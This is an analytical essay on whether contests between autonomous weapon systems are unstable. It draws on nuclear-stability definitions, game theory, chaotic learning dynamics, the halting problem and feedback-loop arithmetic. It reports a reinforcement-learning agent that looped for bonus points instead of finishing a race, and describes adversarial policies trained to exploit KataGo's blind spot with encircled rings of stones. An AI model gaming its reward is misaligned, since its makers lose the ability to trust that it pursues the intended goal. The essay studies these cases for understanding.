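# Is automated warfare unstable? Arguments about two opposing autonomous forces and whether their contest can be predicted

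## The claim and what "unstable" means in it

Automated warfare is fighting in which software decides how a force responds to its opponent, with no person making the decision at the moment of action. Some strategists hold that a contest between two such forces is unstable. They mean several things: that nobody can predict how the contest will go, that a small incident can grow faster than people can step in, and that each side does better by attacking first. Other analysts answer that fear of retaliation would keep the peace, or that people would keep enough control to stop trouble early. Most of the dispute dates from the second half of the 2010s, though its vocabulary comes from the nuclear standoff between the United States and the Soviet Union.

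In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, Altmann and Sauer (2017) imagine a severe political crisis in which two adversaries both believe war could break out. Each has positioned a swarm of armed drones close to the other's, a swarm being a large group of aircraft that coordinate among themselves. At that distance, a swarm would have only a fraction of a second to evade an attack or shoot back, and drones that wait may never get to fire, so software decides whether to shoot. One swarm's software could then trigger an attack because it mistakes a glint of sunlight for a rocket flame, because the other swarm manoeuvres suddenly, or because of a malfunction.

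Altmann and Sauer claim only that a false sign like this could trigger escalation, but the steps are easy to fill in. Swarm A fires at a threat that does not exist. Swarm B detects real fire and shoots back, correctly following its own rules. Swarm A then detects real fire too. From the second shot on, neither swarm is making a mistake, and better sensors would no longer help because the attacks are now real. The commanders on both sides may learn of the exchange only after it is over.

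### Weapons, loops and escalation

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. This wording follows a 2012 Pentagon directive, but Leys (2018), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises*, found that few scholars or policy makers agree on a precise definition. Read literally, the Pentagon's wording covers some fairly old weapons, such as the Phalanx gun on US Navy ships, which can find and fire at incoming missiles by itself because the ship might be lost in the time a sailor needs to approve the shot.

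Altmann and Sauer would call a system of that kind automatic rather than autonomous, because it repeats pre-programmed actions within tight limits, in orderly surroundings, against objects and not people. They use "autonomous" for a system that works for long periods in open and changing surroundings, against many kinds of target, including inhabited vehicles and individual people, and that may adapt its behaviour. They concede that the border is blurry, and give the example of a defence that fires on the source of incoming fire.

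A gun that only destroys incoming missiles gives the other side little to respond to. If it also fires at the launcher, and the launcher belongs to another automated system, the two machines are responding to each other. For stability, then, a weapon's sophistication probably matters less than whether its actions can trigger the opponent's weapons.

Analysts usually describe human control by its place in a "loop", the repeating cycle of observing, deciding and acting. A human in the loop must approve each attack. A human on the loop watches and can stop the weapon, which otherwise carries on. If nobody can stop it in time, the human is out of the loop. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, points out that the person on the loop acts late, because signals take time to arrive and the person then has to recognize the problem and decide how to respond. The damage a failing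 weapon can do depends on how dangerous its task is and how long that delay lasts. In the glint scene, the whole exchange might be over before a supervisor could respond, in which case even a working off switch would make no difference.

Escalation is a step from peace to war, or from one level of violence to a higher one, such as from conventional to nuclear weapons. It need not be deliberate. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) distinguishes accidental from inadvertent escalation. In accidental escalation, a state does something it never intended, through a malfunction, human error or weak control over its forces. In inadvertent escalation, it acts on purpose without knowing that the act crosses an adversary's red line. Swarm A's shot at the glint is accidental. B's return fire could well be inadvertent, because its programmers wanted it to shoot back but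 may have had no idea how A's government would take it.

Deterrence means preventing an attack by making the potential attacker expect to lose more than it would gain. Between nuclear powers, it depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing an attack.

In game theory, a game is any situation in which each party's outcome depends on the others' choices as well as its own. A strategy is a full plan of what to do in every situation that may come up, and a payoff is the value a party puts on the result. Control software is almost literally a strategy, since its designers fix its responses, or at least how the software learns them, before the crisis begins.

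### Stable in physics, stable in strategy

An equilibrium is stable if the system returns to it after a small disturbance, and unstable if the disturbance grows. A marble at the bottom of a bowl rolls back when nudged, but one balanced on top of an upturned bowl rolls off. For the two swarms, the equilibrium is the standoff in which nobody fires, and the glint is the small disturbance. Once both sides have switched their software on, whether the disturbance grows depends on the response rules and the physical surroundings, and no longer on what either government wants.

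Strategists mostly use the word in a different sense. The US Office of Technology Assessment, an agency that advised Congress, set out two definitions in a 1985 report on ballistic missile defence, and Altmann and Sauer build on both. Crisis stability is the degree to which the make-up of the two sides' forces would, in a crisis, "reduce incentives to initiate the use of nuclear weapons". The agency pictured leaders weighing the risk of striking first against the risk that the other side will. They have more reason to strike first when they are less confident of avoiding war and when they gain more by striking first rather than second.

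This explains why the agency counted missile submarines as stabilising. An attacker could not expect to destroy many of them at sea, so striking first would gain little. Large numbers of accurate land-based missiles with several warheads each were destabilising, because they threatened the weapons the other side would need to retaliate. Weapons also counted as destabilising if they pushed leaders to attack before they had time to collect reliable information and think. This part of the definition applies most directly to machines. Equal forces do not guarantee stability. The Office of Technology Assessment described a situation in which both sides have roughly equal missile defences and each has a chance of surviving only if it strikes first.

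The instability comes partly from fear. CSIS's *Advanced Strategic SA Capabilities and Stability Risks* traces this idea to the economist and nuclear strategist Thomas Schelling, who saw the danger as one side striking simply because it thought the other was about to.

Arms-race stability concerns "the effect of planned deployments on the scope and pace of the arms race". A deployment is destabilising if it is likely to draw a matching deployment from the other side, which then draws a still larger one from the first. This process takes years of budgeting and production. The agency did not think every arms race was bad, since a race in purely defensive systems might wind down once both sides had protected themselves. The two kinds of instability also reinforce each other. Altmann and Sauer cite the multi-warhead missile as a product of the arms race that made crises more dangerous, and the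 nuclear submarine as a case where worry about crises contributed to the arms race.

These definitions are disputed conventions. The Carnegie Endowment (2013) observed that those who want to redefine "strategic stability" have never settled on a single replacement, and it listed the pair of crisis and arms-race stability as the narrowest of three senses in use. PIR Center's *Stability by Any Other Name* (2025) still takes that pair as a baseline. A bigger difficulty here is that the definitions are about nuclear weapons, and the swarms in the glint scene are not nuclear. CISSM's *Crisis Stability in the Twenty-First Century* has a broader definition that fits them, in which a confrontation has crisis stability when the parties have no incentive to preempt or escalate, whatever the reason.

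### Three claims that travel together

"Automated warfare is unstable" can mean that a small disturbance grows or that each side has reason to strike first. The arms-race definition is closer to the first sense, but the growth is in procurement rather than gunfire. None of these senses concerns whether an observer can forecast the outcome, though people often bring up unpredictability first. The claims about prediction, feedback and incentive are therefore separate.

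Altmann and Sauer combine a claim about prediction with one about feedback when they write that the interaction of autonomous swarms is unpredictable and could lead to escalation. Both claims may be true, but the second does not follow from the first. Tosses of a fair coin are unpredictable, but they do not escalate. In a thousand tosses, each is as uncertain as the last, yet the number of heads almost always lands within fifty of 500. Similarly, it could be impossible to predict which drone in two opposing swarms will fire, or when, even though every exchange ends after a shot or two.

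Conversely, an escalation can be entirely predictable and still be a disaster. Suppose the software on each side fires two shots for every one it detects. A single stray shot leads to two in reply, then four, then eight, and 512 in the tenth volley if the ammunition lasts.

The incentive to strike first is separate from both predictability and escalation. If two air forces keep their planes in the open, and each can destroy the other's on the ground in one raid, the result is easy to predict because whoever goes first wins. No exchange builds up, because the loser has nothing left to reply with. But crisis stability is about as poor as it can be, because each side has a strong reason to attack first.

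The claims affect one another. If leaders believe that any small incident will escalate out of control, they will see less chance of avoiding war, and on the Office of Technology Assessment's reasoning that gives them more reason to strike first. The effect of unpredictability is less clear. It might frighten a government into acting early or make it more careful, and I know of no general argument that settles which.

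Each claim also needs different evidence. A failed forecast supports only the claim about prediction. The claim about feedback requires evidence that responses grow from one round to the next, and the claim about incentive requires comparing how a side fares when it strikes first with how it fares when its opponent does.

### Who made the argument

A short version appeared in the same 1985 report. A space-based missile defence would have to hit rockets while their engines were still burning, which leaves so little time that its command would need some automation. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that a malfunction or a situation nobody had programmed for could set off a fatal chain of action and reaction between the two sides' nuclear forces. It also argued that automation might be stabilising because it forces planners to think through in advance what could happen and how they would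 want to respond, although they could include only a limited number of contingencies.

Scharre, at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, came to the problem from the study of accidents. Much of his 2016 report is about weapons that fail their own side, by hitting friendly troops or civilians or by escalating a crisis that nobody wanted to escalate. He then considers the effect of an opponent. Everyone who works at a nuclear power plant wants it to run safely, but an army faces people who are trying to make its systems fail and who keep their own algorithms secret. His main analogy is the stock-market "flash crash" of 2010, though he notes that war has no arbiter to call "time out" the way regulators can halt trading. In Foreign Policy (2018), he called the military version a "flash war". He favours combining people with machines and keeping a person in the loop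 wherever feasible.

Altmann and Sauer, a physicist and a political scientist, extended the worry from operations to strategy, mainly by adding an argument about incentives. Swarms spare the attacker's soldiers, can be cheap, and are hard to defend against, and they think this rewards whoever attacks first. They want a binding international ban, and both belong to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, so they are advocates as well as analysts. Still, their claim is more limited than popular versions of it. They say that escalation need not follow under all conditions, and that the mechanisms they describe would not take effect against an adversary without autonomous weapons. Scharre wrote in 2016 that autonomous weapons generally did not exist, but the war in Ukraine has since made that statement out of date.

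Those who rely on deterrence reply that governments will neither start a war nor let their machines start one while the other side can still do them unacceptable damage. Horowitz and colleagues attribute part of the relative peace between nuclear powers in the twentieth century to this threat. Others point to human restraint, arguing that people are involved with these weapons at every stage and would hold back or step in. CNA's *AI and Autonomy in War* makes the related point that the common fears ignore the larger process through which militaries use force.

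Neither reply addresses the claim about prediction. Deterrence bears mainly on incentive. It gives a government reason not to attack and to write cautious software beforehand, but it cannot undo a shot the software has already fired by mistake at a glint of light. Restraint bears on feedback, and it only works if someone has time to use it.

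## Why the outcome of a contest between two machines is hard to predict

The outcome of a contest between two machines is hard to predict because, in a real confrontation, nobody has both sides' programs, and even the makers of one program may not know what it will do. A computer that runs the same program on the same inputs does the same thing every time, so someone who had both programs and knew the exact starting conditions could predict a simple contest by running it in a simulator.

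### Secret software and missing tests

Governments guard the software in their weapons. Altmann and Sauer think no state would let foreign inspectors read it, and that an inspection would prove little anyway, because the owner could change the software back within minutes. Spies can get around some of this secrecy by stealing the software, which is easy to copy and, as Altmann and Sauer point out, can be reached over computer networks. But a stolen copy only shows how the weapon behaved on the day of the theft, and its owner may have updated it since.

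Having the code helps a machine's makers predict its behaviour less than one might expect. Some of the most capable control software comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, usually in a simulated world, and comes to favour the ones that raise its score. The result is an enormous collection of numbers rather than a set of rules that a person could read. *The Cautious Path to Strategic Advantage* (Eckersley, 2018), a paper for military planners from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, gives the example of a program trained on a speedboat racing game. The program drove in loops collecting bonus points and never finished the race, which the researchers did not expect even though they had chosen the score themselves.

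Eckersley expects machines to behave worse in conditions their training did not cover, such as rare weather or an enemy deliberately feeding their sensors strange data. Image-recognition software has a related weakness because it usually cannot detect unfamiliar inputs. A battlefield also lacks the settled rules of Go and chess.

Engineers normally find surprises like these by testing. Companies that make collision-avoidance equipment for airliners can test their units against each other because everyone involved wants the planes to miss. Hostile armies can't test together, and Altmann and Sauer conclude that nobody can test the interaction of opposing swarms before a war. Each side can only build an imitation of its opponent. Feldman, Dant and Massey (2019), in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems*, want militaries to run extensive simulations against a wide variety of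 adversaries, which would surely catch some failures. But these simulations only predict the outcome against simulated adversaries, and the real enemy has good reason to build something that doesn't resemble them.

Feldman and colleagues think it "may be impossible" to predict with confidence how a conflict between two equally matched, highly capable autonomous systems would unfold. They expect a mismatch to end in a rout, which is easy to predict. A force with five times as many drones and twice the range will probably win unless its software fails badly. Eckersley goes further and calls the interactions between opposing nations' systems "impossible to model". That is too strong as worded, because anyone can build a model, but it is hard to know whether to believe the model's results.

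### Why a good strategy is partly random

The outcome would be hard to predict even if both sides published their programs, because an enemy can exploit whatever he can predict. Scharre calls this behavioural hacking. If a drone always dodges left, the enemy aims left. The drone can counter this by dodging at random, and mathematicians worked out how to do this well almost a century ago.

Matching pennies is the smallest example. Anna and Ben each put down a coin, having secretly chosen heads or tails. Anna wins a penny from Ben if the coins match, and Ben wins a penny from Anna if they differ. If Anna plays heads with probability $p$ and Ben with probability $q$, Anna's average gain per round is

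$$(2p-1)(2q-1).$$

Suppose Anna plays heads with probability $p = 0.6$. Ben can then win an average of a fifth of a penny per round by always playing tails. If she plays heads half the time, the first bracket is zero, so her average winnings are zero whatever Ben does. Ben can protect himself the same way.

The mathematician John von Neumann proved in 1928 that a whole class of games has a solution of this kind. There must be two players with a finite number of moves, and the game must be zero-sum, meaning that one player's gain is always the other's loss. Every such game has a value $v$. One player can secure an average of at least $v$, and the other can hold that average down to at most $v$. If $A$ is the table of payoffs to the first player, and $x$ and $y$ list the probabilities with which the two players choose their moves, then

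$$\max_x \min_y \; x^{T}Ay \;=\; \min_y \max_x \; x^{T}Ay \;=\; v.$$

The left side is the best the first player can do when the opponent knows the mixture $x$ and picks the most damaging reply. On the right, the opponent has to commit first. Since the two sides are equal, a player with the correct mixture could announce it and lose nothing, as long as the opponent can't predict the individual draws.

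One side can gain on average even when both play their best. Suppose an attacker must choose between two depots, one worth 2 points and the other worth 1, while the defender can guard only one, and a guarded depot yields nothing. The defender does best by choosing at random and guarding the more valuable depot two times in three, while the attacker does best by also choosing at random but raiding that depot only one time in three. The attacker then gains an average of two-thirds of a point per raid. Nobody can know which depot the attacker will choose next, but anyone who knows the payoffs can forecast a total gain of close to 200 points over 300 raids.

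Von Neumann's minimax theorem is a serious problem for the idea that automated war must be unpredictable. In the games it covers, both sides may choose their moves at random, and the average result is still fixed if they choose with the right probabilities. A player who only wants to secure that average does not need to know the other side's software. But the theorem covers only zero-sum games, and war is not zero-sum, since both sides can end up worse off than if neither had fought. The theorem also concerns averages, and two governments may fight only once. Finally, it does not help players who have not yet found the right probabilities, and in a complicated game perhaps no one has.

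### When both sides learn

Most players, human or machine, arrive at a strategy by trying things and keeping what works. Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002), in *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, found that even in a slightly altered version of rock-paper-scissors, this process need not lead to von Neumann's solution or, more generally, to a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing alone.

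In their model, two players meet again and again, and each gradually shifts towards the moves that have been doing well. If the first player chooses move $i$ with frequency $x_i$, and $y$ lists the second player's frequencies, then $x_i$ changes at the rate

$$\dot{x}_i = x_i\left[(Ay)_i - x\cdot Ay\right].$$

The bracket is move $i$'s payoff minus the player's average payoff, so moves that earn more than average become more common and those that earn less become rarer. The second player follows the same rule with her own payoffs. The equations contain no randomness, so the starting frequencies determine all later frequencies.

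A win scores 1 and a loss scores -1, and Sato and colleagues varied the score for a tie. In the ordinary game, where a tie scores 0, the players' frequencies never settled, but they moved in regular patterns that an observer could extrapolate. The researchers then gave one player a small score for a tie and subtracted the same amount from the other, which keeps the game zero-sum. Of the five starting points they gave figures for, three led to chaos when a tie was worth 0.25, and four did when it was worth 0.5. Regular and chaotic starting points lay so close together that nobody could say beforehand which kind an arbitrary one would be.

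Chaos here means that two almost identical starting points move apart exponentially. The Lyapunov exponent measures how fast they do so. When a tie was worth 0.25, the largest exponent Sato and colleagues found was about 0.049 per unit of the model's time. At that rate, an error of one part in a thousand in measuring the players' habits ruins a forecast after roughly 140 time units. Measuring them a thousand times more accurately would extend the forecast by only another 140 units.

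The payoffs were more regular than the moves. Each player's average payoff over time exactly matched the Nash equilibrium payoff, though it fluctuated more than it would have at equilibrium. This changed when the game was no longer zero-sum. If ties gave the two players a positive combined payoff, each player stayed close to a single move for longer and longer stretches and switched at irregular moments.

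Sato and colleagues also conjecture that sufficiently sophisticated learners will end up either at the equilibrium or in chaos, because in both cases forecasting the opponent brings no gain. If one side's learning follows a regular pattern, an opponent with even a crude ability to extrapolate will exploit it. Adding a player may also lead to chaos. Griffin, Semonsen and Belmonte (2020), in *Generalized Hamiltonian Dynamics and Chaos in Evolutionary Games on Networks*, showed that ordinary rock-paper-scissors, which is not chaotic between two players, becomes chaotic when three players each face the other two.

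Rock-paper-scissors has only three moves. Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, gave each of two players 50. They filled the payoff tables with random numbers, so that their results would describe typical games rather than a hand-picked one, and used a number $\Gamma$ to set how far the players' interests conflicted. At $\Gamma = -1$ the game is zero-sum, and at $\Gamma = 0$ the two players' payoffs are unrelated. Each player keeps a running score $Q_i$ for every move and updates it after each step:

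$$Q_i(t+1) = (1-\alpha)\,Q_i(t) + \sum_j \Pi_{ij}\,x_j(t).$$

The sum is move $i$'s average payoff against the opponent's current mixture $x_j$, where $\Pi_{ij}$ is its payoff against move $j$. The player then chooses move $i$ with probability proportional to $e^{\beta Q_i}$. Here $\alpha$ is the rate of forgetting, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the player favours moves with higher $Q_i$.

The players' strategies settled down when the game was nearly zero-sum and the players forgot quickly, but generally did not when payoffs were unrelated and memories were long. In much of this latter range, the strategies changed chaotically. In the most complex case that Galla and Farmer illustrated, the probability of a move could stay near zero for a long time, falling as low as $10^{-72}$, and then suddenly become very high. The players' total earnings also went through quiet periods broken by bursts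 of large swings, as prices do in financial markets. An analyst who had seen only a quiet period would have badly underestimated what could happen next.

Chaos is also harder to predict when it has more dimensions. People often forecast by finding a past moment that resembles the present one and checking what followed, which works when the chaos has few dimensions. Sato and colleagues put the practical limit at about five, beyond which the method needs an enormous amount of past data. The chaos in Galla and Farmer's games could have far more dimensions, and they conjecture that in some of these games no method of learning from past play would succeed. In *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018) found that for games with many possible moves, the range of conditions in which learning settles down shrinks towards nothing as players are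 added.

How much of this applies to war is debatable. War probably lies between the zero-sum case and the case where the two sides' payoffs are unrelated, since one side's gain is mostly the other's loss but both lose from escalation. Galla and Farmer found the most complex chaos between these cases, around $\Gamma = -0.6$, and said they did not understand why. They also compared their settings with estimates from experiments on people and concluded that real decision-makers may well be near or inside the chaotic range. Most of those experiments, however, used small games.

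These models, however, all describe slow adjustment over many encounters, which is closer to two armies revising their drone software month after month than to two swarms shooting at each other for ten seconds. *Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games* (2017) reports chaos even when each player has only two moves, but also notes that real players would probably change how they learn as the game went on. Changing the learning rule can remove the chaos. In *Replicator-mutator dynamics of Rock-Paper-Scissors game* (Chakraborty, Agarwal and Chakraborty, 2023), adding mistakes to the learning process sometimes brought the players to equilibrium. So simple contests can become unpredictable without any randomness, but it's unclear how often real weapons would be in that situation.

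### What no computer can work out

Even an analyst who had both programs, the payoffs and the exact state of the battlefield might have no method of finding the winner. The halting problem is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever on a given input. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing proved that no program can do this for every program and every input. If a checker always gave the right answer, someone could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite, looping forever if the answer is "it stops" and stopping if the answer is "it loops". The checker would be wrong about this program whichever answer it gave, so no perfect checker can exist.

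In *Magic: The Gathering Is Turing Complete*, Churchill, Biderman and Herrick (2019) arranged cards from a popular trading-card game so that two players would carry out any chosen computation simply by following the rules. The first player wins if and only if the computation stops. No general method can determine whether any given computation stops (the halting problem), so none can determine who will win, even though neither player has any real choice left and the result doesn't depend on luck or hidden cards.

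"Magic: The Gathering Is Turing Complete" describes a computer built within the card game. It needs unlimited memory, which creature tokens provide because the rules don't limit their number. Weapons have finite memory, fuel and ammunition. A machine with $n$ bits of memory has at most $2^n$ possible states, so an analyst with enough time could run a simulation with no outside input until it stopped or began to repeat itself, and a drone battle ends at the latest when the batteries run out. The halting problem therefore doesn't prove that nobody can predict automated war. But an opponent who learns the forecast can still do something else, much like the program in Turing's proof, which does the opposite of what is predicted for it.

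For real weapons, the obstacle to prediction is the size of the calculation. A kilobyte of memory can be in any of $2^{8192}$ states, a number with more than 2,400 digits. Galla and Farmer compare tic-tac-toe with chess. Tic-tac-toe has 765 possible positions, and children soon discover that perfect play ends in a draw. Chess has roughly $10^{47}$ positions and $10^{123}$ possible sequences of moves, and nobody knows what perfect play looks like.

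Simulating one battle is comparatively easy, but the analyst does not know the exact positions, the wind or what each sensor will pick up, and so has to cover a vast number of possible battles. Simulating a sample of a million will give a close estimate of how often each side wins, provided the simulated conditions resemble the real ones. But the sample can easily miss a rare situation in which the stronger side collapses, and an opponent may be searching for that situation.

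### A bad Go player that beats a superhuman one

Go is a good place to look for such blind spots, because the rules never change and both players can see the whole board. KataGo is a freely available Go program that, at full strength, plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained another program purely to beat it. They kept KataGo fixed so that it could not adapt, while the attacker played against it repeatedly and could consult KataGo's network when planning moves. The attacker won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, even though the attacker plays Go badly enough that human amateurs can beat it.

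The attacker's best-known trick is to get KataGo to build a ring of connected stones and then gradually surround it. KataGo plays as if the ring were safe until the stones can no longer be saved, whereas an experienced human would usually see the danger. The attacker also won a few games against other strong programs, though it had never trained on them. Human experts can learn the trick, and one of the researchers, a strong amateur, used it to beat superhuman programs without a computer's help.

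As in rock-paper-scissors, an amateur beats the attacker, the attacker beats KataGo, and KataGo beats the amateur. A rating based on past matches would put KataGo far above both and would wrongly predict almost all of its games against the attacker. This is a problem for any military that plans to predict a war from its software's performance in trials.

Attempts to fix this weakness have had limited success. KataGo's developers added positions from the ring attack to its training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then trained a new attacker against the improved version, which won 91 percent of its games, as reported in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* They also trained a defender and an attacker against each other over repeated rounds, but a new attacker still beat the defender in 81 percent of games. When they built a Go program on a different type of neural network, an attacker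 beat it in 78 percent of games. The defences protected against some older attacks, but most of the reliable new ones were variations on the ring attack.

The attackers in these experiments could practise on an exact copy of the program for as long as they liked, which a real enemy might not be able to do. A side that kept its software secret and changed it often would be harder to beat this way. But an enemy could steal a copy, or might not need to if the software were based on a public model. Feldman and colleagues worry that militaries will adapt large, publicly available models to save money, because an enemy can download the same model and search it for weaknesses, many of which would probably survive the adaptation. A battlefield is also harder to defend than a Go board in most other respects, since it offers an attacker many more kinds of trick.

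### Averages, and the comparison with people

Secrecy, deliberate randomness and continual learning are not by themselves reasons to think automated war is less predictable than human war, which has all three. Human wars are hard to forecast too. In February 2022 American officials warned that Kyiv could fall within days, but it did not. Commanders have always hidden their plans, bluffed and varied their routes. People's learning does not reliably settle down either. In the experiment reported in *Cyclic Game Dynamics Driven by Iterated Reasoning* (Frey and Goldstone, 2013), groups played a game similar to rock-paper-scissors that rewards thinking exactly one step ahead of the others, and their choices kept cycling.

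Planners also don't need to forecast every shot, since an average can be steady even when single events are not, as with a thousand coin tosses. Average payoffs were steady in Sato and colleagues' chaotic games, and a more recent study found steady averages in a large group. In *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games*, Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2025) studied a huge population of learners who repeatedly choose between two options, such as two roads that slow down as they fill up. When the learners adapt quickly and the roads differ, the traffic usually becomes chaotic, yet the average share of drivers on each road still converges to its equilibrium value. Even with these steady averages, total travel time was higher than it would have been at equilibrium.

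Copies of the same program do not fail independently, so their errors may not average out as coin tosses do. Scharre warns that one failure could appear in every weapon of a type at the same time. Suppose each of 1,000 drones has a 1 percent chance of mistaking some signal for an attack. If the mistakes are independent, about ten drones will make one, and almost never more than 25. If all the drones run the same software and receive the same signal, there is a 99 percent chance that none of them reacts and a 1 percent chance that all 1,000 do. The average is ten in both cases, but it is a useful forecast only when the mistakes are independent.

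The mistakes of a thousand human pilots are closer to independent, because the pilots differ in experience and temperament, although a shared doctrine or a bad order can make them all go wrong together. Feldman and colleagues recommend building several different models for the same task, so that the whole force does not share one weakness. They add that a given set of data often has only one "best" model, and commercial developers have little reason to build a second.

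Software is easier to predict than people in one respect, because its makers can run it a million times, change one detail and run it again. But an enemy who obtains a copy can do the same, which is how the Go attackers found the weakness they exploited. A rival commander without a copy is worse off than he would be against a human. He can often guess another officer's mistakes by imagining himself in the same position, but a strong human Go player would not think to look for KataGo's misjudgment of a ring of stones.

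Wars between people also usually leave time to correct a forecast. Within weeks of Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, it was obvious that Kyiv had not fallen, and governments changed their plans. If two swarms decide a contest in seconds, each side can rely only on what it believed beforehand.

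## How two automatic response rules can drive each other upward

Two programs can push each other to extremes even when an observer can predict every step with simple arithmetic. In the spring of 2011, Amazon listed two new copies of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book on developmental biology. The cheaper one cost $1,730,045.91, while used copies started at $35.54. *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011) describes how Michael Eisen, a Berkeley biologist whose laboratory wanted a copy, worked out the cause by repeatedly checking the listing.

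### A book for $23.7 million

Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook reset its own price to 1.270589 times profnath's. A full round therefore multiplied both prices by

$$0.9983 \times 1.270589 \approx 1.268.$$

A price that rises 27 percent a round doubles in $\ln 2 / \ln 1.268 \approx 2.9$ rounds, or about three days. When Eisen first looked, bordeebook's copy cost about $2.2 million. Two rounds later it cost $3,536,675.57. Eight more rounds should multiply that by about 6.7, and on April 18 the price peaked at $23,698,655.93, within $50 of the price calculated from the two factors.

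Eisen supposed that profnath owned a copy and wanted to price it just below the competition. He guessed that bordeebook had no copy, relied on its better customer ratings to attract a buyer, and needed a margin to cover the cost of getting the book from someone else. Each rule makes commercial sense on its own, and profnath's always produces a price below its rival's. But profnath undercut bordeebook's price by only 0.17 percent, while bordeebook added 27 percent to profnath's, so both prices rose with each round. To stop the climb by itself, profnath would have had to undercut by more than 21 percent.

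On April 19 profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's followed to $134.97, again 1.27 times as much. Lowering the prices left the faulty rules in place, and by April 23 the book was back up to $237.19 (Anderson, 2011, *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon*). This climb was slower than the first, but at the earlier pace of one round a day, the price would have needed only 51 days to get from $134.97 to its peak. If the first climb began at a similar price, it lasted about seven weeks. Either seller could have stopped it at any time, but people can fail to step in simply because nobody is looking.

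A reader who commented on Anderson's article hoped that the same thing would not happen with weapon systems. Six years later, Altmann and Sauer cited the case, alongside the stock market's flash crash, as evidence that runaway interactions between algorithms already happen. They also point out that the book did no damage, because nobody bought it at that price. War differs in that every round can destroy something.

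### Loop gain

The arithmetic works for any two parties that respond to each other in proportion. Suppose A answers B's last action with one $a$ times as large, and B answers A's with one $b$ times as large. If A begins with an action of size $A_0$, B replies with $bA_0$ and A comes back with $abA_0$. After $n$ rounds, the size of A's action is

$$A_n = (ab)^n A_0.$$

The product $ab$ is the loop gain. The exchange dies away if the loop gain is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. The booksellers' loop gain was 1.268. In the earlier example of software that fires two shots for every one it detects, each multiplier is 2, so the loop gain is 4.

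One aggressive rule does not necessarily cause a runaway, because only the product of the two multipliers matters. If A returns twice what it receives but B returns only 0.4 times what it receives, the loop gain is 0.8 and the exchange fades. If either side's multiplier is zero, the exchange ends at once. A swarm that evades instead of shooting back has a multiplier of zero, as long as the other side does not mistake the manoeuvre for an attack.

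Strict tit for tat has a loop gain of exactly 1, so the exchange neither grows nor ends. Small errors can upset this balance. If both sides try to return exactly what they receive, but each overestimates incoming fire by a tenth, the loop gain is $1.1 \times 1.1 = 1.21$. The exchange then doubles in fewer than four rounds, although each side believes it is only matching the other.

An exchange that dies away can still do a lot of damage first. When $ab$ is below 1, A's actions add up to

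$$A_0 + abA_0 + (ab)^2A_0 + \cdots = \frac{A_0}{1-ab}.$$

With a loop gain of 0.5, the total is twice the first action. At 0.9 it is ten times, and at 0.99 a hundred times, so a gain just below 1 is still not very safe.

### Richardson's arms race

Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist who served in an ambulance unit during the First World War, had analysed a continuous version of this process long before anyone automated it. His subject was arms races between countries. As Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, writes them, the equations are

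$$\frac{dx}{dt} = ky - ax + g, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = lx - by + h.$$

Here $x$ and $y$ are the two countries' levels of arms at time $t$, and the left sides are the rates at which those levels change. The coefficients $k$, $l$, $a$ and $b$ are all positive. $k$ and $l$ set how strongly each country reacts to the other's arms, while $a$ and $b$ represent fatigue and expense, which restrain a country more as its own arms increase. The constants $g$ and $h$ represent grievances that push a country to arm regardless of the other's level of arms. They are negative for a country that is content.

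Richardson's model uses $a$ and $b$ for the restraints on escalation, whereas the loop model uses them for the responses that drive an exchange upward. A large $ab$ is therefore safe in Richardson's model but dangerous in the loop model.

To find out when the race settles down, first look for the levels $x_0$ and $y_0$ at which neither side changes. Setting both rates to zero gives

$$x_0 = \frac{bg + kh}{ab - kl}, \qquad y_0 = \frac{lg + ah}{ab - kl},$$

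provided $ab$ and $kl$ differ. Now let $X = x - x_0$ and $Y = y - y_0$ be the distances from that point. The grievances drop out, leaving

$$\frac{dX}{dt} = kY - aX, \qquad \frac{dY}{dt} = lX - bY.$$

If both distances change in proportion to $e^{\lambda t}$, the two equations can hold together only when $(\lambda + a)(\lambda + b) = kl$, or

$$\lambda^2 + (a+b)\lambda + (ab - kl) = 0.$$

The disturbance shrinks if both solutions for $\lambda$ are negative and generally grows if either is positive. Both solutions are real. Their sum, $-(a+b)$, is negative, and their product is $ab - kl$. If $ab > kl$, the solutions have the same sign, so both must be negative and the equilibrium is stable. If $ab < kl$, one is positive and the equilibrium is unstable.

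This is the loop-gain rule again. If the second country held its arms fixed at $y$, the first would settle at $(ky + g)/a$, so each extra unit of $y$ eventually adds $k/a$ units to $x$. Likewise, each extra unit of $x$ eventually adds $l/b$ units to $y$. The product of these two ratios, $kl/ab$, is the loop gain, and it is below 1 exactly when $ab > kl$.

The condition does not depend on the grievances $g$ and $h$. The lecture notes *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* point out that an unstable pair can race even when $g$ and $h$ are both negative and neither country has any aggressive intent, if arms are already high enough for fear to outweigh contentment. Richardson suspected that defensiveness causes much of what people blame on aggression.

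Richardson tried the model on the years before 1914, with France and Russia on one side and Germany and Austria-Hungary on the other. For simplicity, he assumed that both alliances had the same reaction and fatigue, and he treated trade between them as negative armament that offset some of the spending. The four countries' combined defence budgets rose from £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913. When he plotted the yearly increase against the total, the points lay close to a straight line with a slope of about 0.73 a year. The balance point, where the increase would be zero, was about £195 million. Spending above that point was roughly £4 million in 1909, then £10 million, £20 million, £44 million and £94 million, slightly more than doubling each year.

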